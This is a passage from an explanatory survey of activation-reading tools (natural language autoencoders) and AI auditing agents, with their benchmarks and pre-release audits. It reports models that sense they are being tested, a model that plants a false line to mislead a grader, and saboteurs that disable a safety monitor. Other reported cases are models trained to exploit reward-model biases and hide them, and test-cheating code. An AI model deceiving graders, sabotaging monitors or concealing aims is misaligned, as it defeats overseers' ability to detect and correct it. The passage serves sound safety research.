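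Suppose the verbalizer writes three descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first and less likely to write ones like the last. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. By the end of training, the FVE is 0.6 to 0.8.

Training and running the verbalizer both take a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The trained verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

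#### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers, so a description earns a high reward if the reconstructor can use it, even if it is false or people can't read it. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the text that produced the activation.

Early runs without the warm start did produce something like a private code, with descriptions becoming garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start prevents this by beginning with readable English, and a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from that style. Even so, the writing got steadily worse during training.

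Descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose. The researchers tested this with questions whose answers they could work out from the text, and performance improved for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of this ability after the warm start.

### Checking descriptions against the model

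#### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a rabbit that earlier researchers had studied with attribution graphs, this time using Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this reflected a planned rhyme, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers calculated the difference *Δ* between them. They then added this difference to the original model's activation at the line break:

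*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × *Δ* / ‖*Δ*‖

where *α* sets the strength of the push.

With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

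The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, the push produced many more odd numbers. The edit changed only the wording about rewards, so it didn't directly promote any particular number. However, the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not reproduce when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

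Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection between the activation and the choice. But they doubt that this proves the activation represents a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, could respond to the same intervention in the same way.

#### The rigged calculator

During an audit of Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator and had then relied on its own result.

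An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the calculator's output. The graph is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the verbalizer's text. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. As they describe it, the graph confirms where the answer came from but doesn't settle whether the model had such a plan.

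In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

#### Hidden codes

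Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. These changes should have ruined the reconstruction if the reconstructor relied on odd details of wording or order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the gap between original and altered descriptions did not widen during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but it also removed information.

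These tests would probably miss a code that uses ordinary words with the wrong meaning. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "lamp" when the text mentions a mirror, and the reconstructor has learned to treat "lamp" as "mirror". Translating the explanation into French would change "lamp" to "lampe", and the reconstruction could still succeed.

#### Arithmetic with activations

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a verbalizer responds to the contents of the activation. They combined the activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". Across NLAs for four open models, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted one. In cases where the third word alone ("woman" here) never produced the expected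 word, 77–82% of descriptions still named it. No text had produced these combined activations, so the verbalizers could not have been reproducing a passage from memory.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test models in simulated dangerous situations before releasing them. The results may be misleading if the model recognises the simulation and behaves better than it otherwise would. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and researchers want to know how often they recognise one without mentioning it.

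In one simulation, Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and didn't mention a test in its written reasoning. An NLA description from the same conversation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers can't directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so they varied conditions that should affect recognition and checked whether the NLA measure changed as expected. They sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as showing awareness if a separate language model found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions.

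- **Tests and real use.** Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of conversations from a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.
- **Pushing the activations.** The researchers took the difference between activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and for a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
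- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite test questions to look like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages. With 50 descriptions per conversation, an error rate of one in 1,000 would flag about 5% of conversations by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail simulation, it detected awareness less often than awareness appeared in the model's own writing, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

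Šekrst and Geld object that an activation might represent the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief about being tested. Such an activation would change in the same way when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Style is a less convincing explanation for the second experiment, where the push came from an explicit statement about testing. But that push might represent the topic of testing without representing the model's belief that it is being tested.

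### False details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses. The researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to which claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of claims about the text were false, and that this share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true. However, neighbouring activations share much of their information, so this repetition is weaker evidence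 than agreement between independent sources.

They also tried deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to identify individual false claims. All these findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's own processing.

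The problem looks worse in open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures are an upper limit on the share of false claims. When the researchers repeated the training on three open models, confabulation rose along with the FVE. The models and scoring methods differ from Anthropic's, which may explain why Anthropic saw no such rise.

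The same descriptions were still informative enough that a language model, given only the description, could pick out the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. One passage gave a singer's stage name and then his real name. Its description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but offered three wrong names.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

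Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies it. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from that link alone. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

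The argument about the training objective seems right, and there is evidence that it matters in practice. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and its descriptions picked out the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirmed that the round trip worked and did not show that the descriptions were good. Probes classified the same activations better than his reader did. Lek and colleagues also cite Zhang and Turner's finding that NLAs with different warm starts could reconstruct activations about equally well even though their descriptions differed in plausibility.

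#### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on the specific claims in a description. For each claim *c* in a description *z*, Dingeto changed the claim to a false alternative and left the rest alone. If a description mentioned a concert in Vienna, for instance, the edited version might say Prague. The claim counts as grounded if the reconstruction score *r* drops by more than a threshold *τ*:

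*r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with *c* flipped) > *τ*

The score is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

An NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.84 overall, but only 4.2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, but hiding its content words lowered the score drastically. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend on the general subject and very little on any single detail.

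The true share of grounded claims is probably higher, because reconstruction isn't very sensitive to individual pieces of information. In a separate check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The other claims could also be true, since a true claim can be unnecessary for the reconstruction. Still, the test shows that a high score is almost no evidence for any particular detail.

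Many of the details may be missing from the activation. Probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. If details are missing, a verbalizer that always gives specifics will have to make some of them up.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on a false statement, as in the lamp and mirror example. When a separately trained reconstructor was given the same descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Swapping the reconstructor is therefore a better test for this kind of code than paraphrasing. These codes appeared in small artificial systems,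 so it is unknown how common they are in large NLAs.

#### When no other check exists

Anthropic's researchers advise users to look for recurring themes, treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. This worked well for the Russian replies, where the description suggested a cause that the researchers could look for in the training data. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice fails where users most need it. If a deployed model had a hidden aim, there might be no faulty data to find and no known answer to check the description against.

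### Attempted repairs

#### Training the target model

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it learned to rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the score without making more claims grounded. Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, changes the target model. During the target model's training, small linear predictors read its activations and try to identify chosen facts about the text. The training loss becomes

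language-modelling loss + *w* × predictors' loss

where *w* sets how much the predictors count. This pushes the target model to keep those facts in a form that is easy to read.

In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Probes could read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbalizer stated it correctly only 44–46% of the time with RECAP and almost never without it.

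RECAP requires someone to choose the facts in advance and retrain the target model. It could help a developer keep certain information readable, but it wouldn't reveal an aim that nobody had thought to look for. Outside auditors usually can't retrain the model.

#### Rewarding a range of possibilities

Lek and colleagues identify a more technical flaw in the squared-error reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, with coordinates (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities. But right and left average to (0, 0), as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the description earns no reward for being informative.

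Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. If the noisy copy points between right and up, the word "horizontal" shows that the original probably pointed right. The reward measures how well the reconstructor removes the noise at many noise levels, so a description that rules out possibilities now increases the reward.

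| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: squared error | Unsupported or contradicted claims: Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy: squared error | Classification accuracy: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims still lacked support. The new reward still favours any claim that helps to predict the activation, even if it is false.

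#### More layers and a fact-checker

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made several changes to an NLA for Qwen3-8B. Their verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers, plus a weighted summary of activations from earlier tokens. A standard NLA receives activations from only one layer and can miss information held elsewhere. For six of the secret-word models, for example, the standard version named the word more reliably when given an activation from a layer earlier than the one it was trained on.

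Bazzani and Mossing also added a reward for factual accuracy, using another language model to check claims against the text and its likely continuations. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a passage about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the fact-checked one described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university, without naming the institution. They therefore added the reward only for the last 50 of 550 training steps, which made the claims substantially more accurate with much less loss of detail.

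The fact-checker ignores claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. It therefore improves the claims a reader could already verify against the text, but it is unknown whether it makes the other claims more reliable.

Their tests also give some of the best evidence that NLAs can reveal information a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions.

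#### Longer training

In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every score rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and detecting concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations, but stopped improving at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. That may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

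With more training, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem and less useful for dating a book, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces some information an auditor would want with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction would therefore have picked a worse tool for both tasks.

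## Sending an AI agent to audit a model

An activation reader describes the activation it is given, so an investigator still has to start the conversations, pick the tokens to read and decide which descriptions matter. An auditing agent is a language model that does this work. It usually gets an open-ended task, such as finding out whether the target model has a hidden aim, and may spend hundreds of steps on it.

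A surrogate imitates the target model, while an auditing agent writes a report of claims about the model, with evidence. The agent might report that a lender's model refuses salaried applicants without direct deposit, and list the queries that revealed this. Readers can't use such a report to predict the model's answer to most inputs, so it has no fidelity score, and they have to judge whether its claims are true.

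An agent can also choose each query based on earlier answers. If it suspected that a model relied on direct deposit, it could invent applicants to test that.

### One audit from start to finish

In 2025 Anthropic published the record of an audit that took about 780 turns, where a turn is one message or one use of a tool. The agent repeatedly queried the target model, compared the answer with its current hypothesis, and chose the next test. It kept its hypotheses and findings in a log file. Besides ordinary chat, it could force the model to begin an answer with particular words, send text without the usual chat formatting, and search the model's training data.

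At turn 30 the agent hypothesised that training had given the model a commercial bias. At turn 126 it searched the training data and found documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in AI training, so it changed its hypothesis. It then spent about 600 more turns testing other subjects. When it found odd behaviour in conversations about beekeeping and sewing, it decided the Oxford study couldn't be the whole cause. In its final report, the agent blamed, with 95% confidence, coordinated false content across nearly every field of knowledge.

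Anthropic's researchers had built the target model, so they knew the right answer. The agent's second hypothesis was close to it, but its final one was further away. The agent's report listed 139 behaviours, although the invented study described only 52 biases, so at least 87 entries must be repeats, side effects or mistakes. Promoting bottled water appears twice, and one entry lists as a problem that the model treats the current year as 2025. Someone who received this report about an unfamiliar model would struggle to tell which entries to trust.

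### A test with a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's habits, so nobody can calculate what share an auditor missed. Researchers avoid this problem by deliberately training a habit or aim, called a planted behaviour, into a test model and checking whether an auditor can find it without being told about it.

The model in the 780-turn audit is the best-known example. Marks and colleagues built it in 2025 from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden aim concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that the language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training:

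1. The model learned from text that included documents about the invented Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others could hurt people, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases when answering users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

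To win, an auditor has to find the root cause of the model's odd habits, not just list them. The model has learned that these habits exploit errors in reward models. An auditor who noticed only the habit involving bottled water might reasonably suspect advertising.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one test, three of four human teams found a model's hidden aim. It also mentions a harder test from 2025, in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed. Four teams are too few to compare auditing methods. A team also can't repeat the test once it knows the answer, whereas an AI agent can restart from the same state as often as researchers like.

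#### The first agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won this test 13% of the time in 2025. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used an outer loop to combine their findings, the win rate rose to 42%.

Some of that increase comes from having more attempts. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), and ten runs would have a 75% chance. If the outer loop combined more than about four runs, it probably failed to recognise some correct answers. The researchers had used this test model while developing the agent, so both win rates may overstate how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar one.

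Searching the training data and using tools that read the model's internals were both key to winning. One of those tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into features that people can label. It helped only when researchers had trained it on the test model's own data, including the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an autoencoder trained this way may work mainly as a roundabout way of searching those documents.

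Anthropic developed two other agents at the same time. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and produces many suspicious transcripts, which a person has to review. It found seven of ten planted behaviours.

### Repeating the test with activation readers

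In a real audit there might be no revealing documents. The harmful data could be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the test in 2026 to see whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could help an agent find the hidden aim without access to the training data.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the 2025 test. It could talk to the target model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of those documents.

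#### Grading the reports

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the agents' reports. A report won if it established that the target model had encoded knowledge of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. For example, the report could name the Oxford study or identify internal states that labelled the model's habits as reward-model biases.

The grader from 2025 had given too little credit for evidence from internal states, so the researchers added a clause to its instructions. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the grader's grades agreed with theirs. The researchers then used this grader unchanged on every run. This is better than using an untested grader, but a second set of hand-graded reports would have been a fairer check, because the grader had been tuned to fit the first. The new clause also matters for the comparison because NLAs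 supply the kind of evidence that now earns more credit.

#### Win rates

According to Anthropic, agents without training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and ran the NLA across the response. Some of the descriptions referred to the habit as a known reward-model bias, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

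The improvement is large, but even with an NLA the agent failed more than five times out of six. The researchers also placed the NLA just before the middle of the network because earlier work on this test model had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.

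NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data, but gave no benefit when agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contains the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, because agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause.

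The NLAs mostly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to its cause. They did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the win rate in any set-up. They showed features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

### AuditBench

A tool that works on one test model may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, by planting 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others need a trigger. For example, a model might give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or favour Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

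The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it, in two ways. The milder method showed the model only examples in which it did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger one, KTO, also showed it confessions to avoid.

The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target model and give it standing instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name up to ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the planted one. Each set-up was run 16 times on every test model, which made 896 runs per set-up. The table shows eight of the set-ups.

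| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling (three set-ups) | The agent writes its own inputs for one of the techniques below | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many fragments of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
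| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper writes many prompts and the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Petri | An automated tester supplies summaries of 50 suspicious conversations | 30.9% |

The three best tools only query the target model. "Scaffolded" means a helper model writes up to 100 different inputs at a time and returns all the results. The same techniques did not help when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

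User sampling, which makes the target write the user's side of a conversation, can uncover a trigger. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so ordinary questions rarely reveal anything. Under user sampling, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies. With the milder concealment training, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the model trained on conversations. None of the tools that read or alter activations helped the agent find this behaviour.

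Those tools did help with others. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. Scaffolded prefilling did slightly better, with 15.

#### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent.

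In many cases the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In other cases the tool distracted it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up problems suggested in the summaries. Another tool steered the target's activations towards honesty, which often made the target admit to faults it didn't have. Agents then investigated these false admissions, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

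Even with good evidence, an agent can fail to form the right hypothesis. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents then asked generic coding questions. Petri's summaries of another model directly described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for flattery.

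These results show that a developer needs to test a tool with the agent that will use it. They shouldn't rule out a tool permanently, because a more capable auditor might use it better.

#### How the planting method changes the result

Averaged across tools, agents found 51.3% of behaviours in models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, and 22.2% in models trained on example conversations with KTO. On this harder second group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

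Training a model on documents that describe its behaviour may make that behaviour easier for it to state. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before concealment training, models trained this way confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. Concealment training with KTO reduced these rates in chat to about 2% and 1%. But scaffolded text completion, in which the model continues plain text, still found 82.6% of the behaviours planted with documents.

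### Audits before release

Anthropic used the agent that holds many conversations in parallel to audit Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic used NLAs in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain the line, but NLA descriptions described it as a way to mislead a grader. The false statement is visible in the program, but the explanation of why the model wrote it depends on the NLA.

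The Russian replies to English prompts are a stronger case, because researchers later found training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which Opus 4.6 switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The Russian conversation included the word "vodka", which might have prompted the switch, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

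This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language from weak clues, which those training examples would encourage. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test of the cause.

#### A blind test of the audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, so it would detect nothing.

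An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations and wrote a report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but this information didn't reach the final report. The averages also obscured it. If 20 of 2,100 conversations show blatant sabotage and score 10 out of 10 for concern, while the rest score 3, the average rises by only 20 × 7 / 2,100, or about 0.07. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

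The harmless models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5 does, which made the saboteurs harder for the agent to identify. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the released model. The test was easy in other ways, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and the sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to see it. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more difficulty with a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, since no single conversation would be incriminating.

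### Planted and natural behaviours

Win rates on test models are useful only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that they are. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often.

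Four tools for reading internal states gave very different results depending on the training method. The researchers' most realistic method mixed the planted examples into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding them afterwards, and this often made the behaviour harder to read. The behaviour was usually much harder still to read in a fresh model trained on the first model's answers. The models had only about a billion parameters, so these effects may differ in size in large models.

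Planting can also make a behaviour artificially hard to find, because it can damage the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models from Pando, the project that trained language models to follow a random decision tree. The original training had taught some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. They had not been trained to keep a secret, so an auditor who learned nothing from that question would have failed because of the damage.

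Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The models whose general abilities recovered most tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, which translates an activation into the words it would make most likely as output. The researchers then planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in medical models and sent an agent to find them. The agent again tended to do better on models that had kept more of their original abilities and style. Planted behaviours can therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so auditors can't simply apply a success rate from one set of test models to a real audit.

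The evidence on naturally occurring behaviours is discouraging so far. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave agents three tools that had helped in tests with planted behaviours: activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders. None helped the agents predict how a natural behaviour would respond to a change in the prompt. The tools could still be useful for discovering natural behaviours, which is a different task.

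The scoring also has problems. In AuditBench, one correct guess among ten counts as a success, but someone auditing a real model would also have to investigate the nine wrong ones. An agent also gets no credit for finding a real fault that the original Llama model already had. Both AuditBench and the NLA test use a language model to judge whether a report is right, and it may count a finding as a match for the planted behaviour even when the finding is too vague for a developer to act on.

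### When the auditor finds nothing

A clean report should reduce suspicion only to the extent that the auditor would have found a problem if there were one. Suppose that before the audit a model has a probability *p* of having a hidden aim, and that the auditor detects such an aim with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the probability of a hidden aim is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

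If *p* is 10% and *d* is 15%, the best rate for NLA agents without training data, a clean report lowers the probability of a hidden aim only to 8.6%. If *d* is 58%, the success rate of AuditBench's best tool, the probability falls to 4.5%. The reduction would be smaller for a model that hides its aim better than the test models do.

Repeating the audit helps if the runs are independent. Ten clean reports at a 15% detection rate would lower the probability to about 2%. But runs of the same agent share habits and tools, so they tend to miss the same things. In AuditBench, an agent with only chat rarely discovered that one model praises Anthropic's researchers, however many times it tried, while a single run with scaffolded user sampling would probably have found this. So after a clean report, a developer would usually learn more from an audit with different tools than from repeating the same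 one.

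## Testing an explanation by the predictions it supports

An explanation of one decision implies what the model would do in other cases. If a lender's model refused an applicant only because of a missed payment, it should approve the same application with the missed payment removed. In a counterfactual test, someone uses the explanation to predict the model's answer to a changed input, then runs the model on that input to check the prediction.

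This test works for any explanation that implies something about the model's answers, including an auditing agent's report. It can also expose a wrong reason that measuring fidelity would not reveal, as in the earlier example of salary and direct deposit.

### Running the test

The procedure is the same for a decision tree, an attribution graph or a paragraph of text:

1. Choose some inputs and make a changed version of each.
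2. Give a predictor, who can be a person or a language model, the original input, the target model's answer to it, and the changed input. The predictor guesses the model's answer to the changed input.
3. Show the predictor the explanation and ask for a second guess.
4. Run the target model on the changed inputs and count the right guesses with and without the explanation.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this two-phase design to isolate the effect of the explanation. Without the first guess, a high score would mean little, because many changes don't affect a model's answer and a predictor who always guesses "same as before" can do well without any explanation.

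Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 changed inputs right without the explanation and 74 with it. Whether luck could explain the gain depends on how many individual guesses went from wrong to right or from right to wrong:

| | Right with explanation | Wrong with explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without explanation | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Wrong without explanation | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

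The explanation corrected ten wrong guesses and spoiled six right ones. If it were useless, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a spoiled guess. The chance of at least ten corrections would then be 14,893/65,536, or 23%, so a useless explanation would often do this well. Even if only four guesses had changed and all four were corrections, the chance of that happening with a useless explanation would be 6%. If guesses were corrected and spoiled at the rates seen here, a test would need about 800 changed inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

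The uncertainty is greater if different people make the two sets of guesses, because one group may simply be better at the task. With 100 guesses in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −8 to +16 percentage points.

A gain of four points is also more impressive when there is little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

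normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here it is 0.04/0.30 = 0.13, so the explanation closed 13% of the gap between the predictor's first guesses and a perfect score.

#### Choosing the changes

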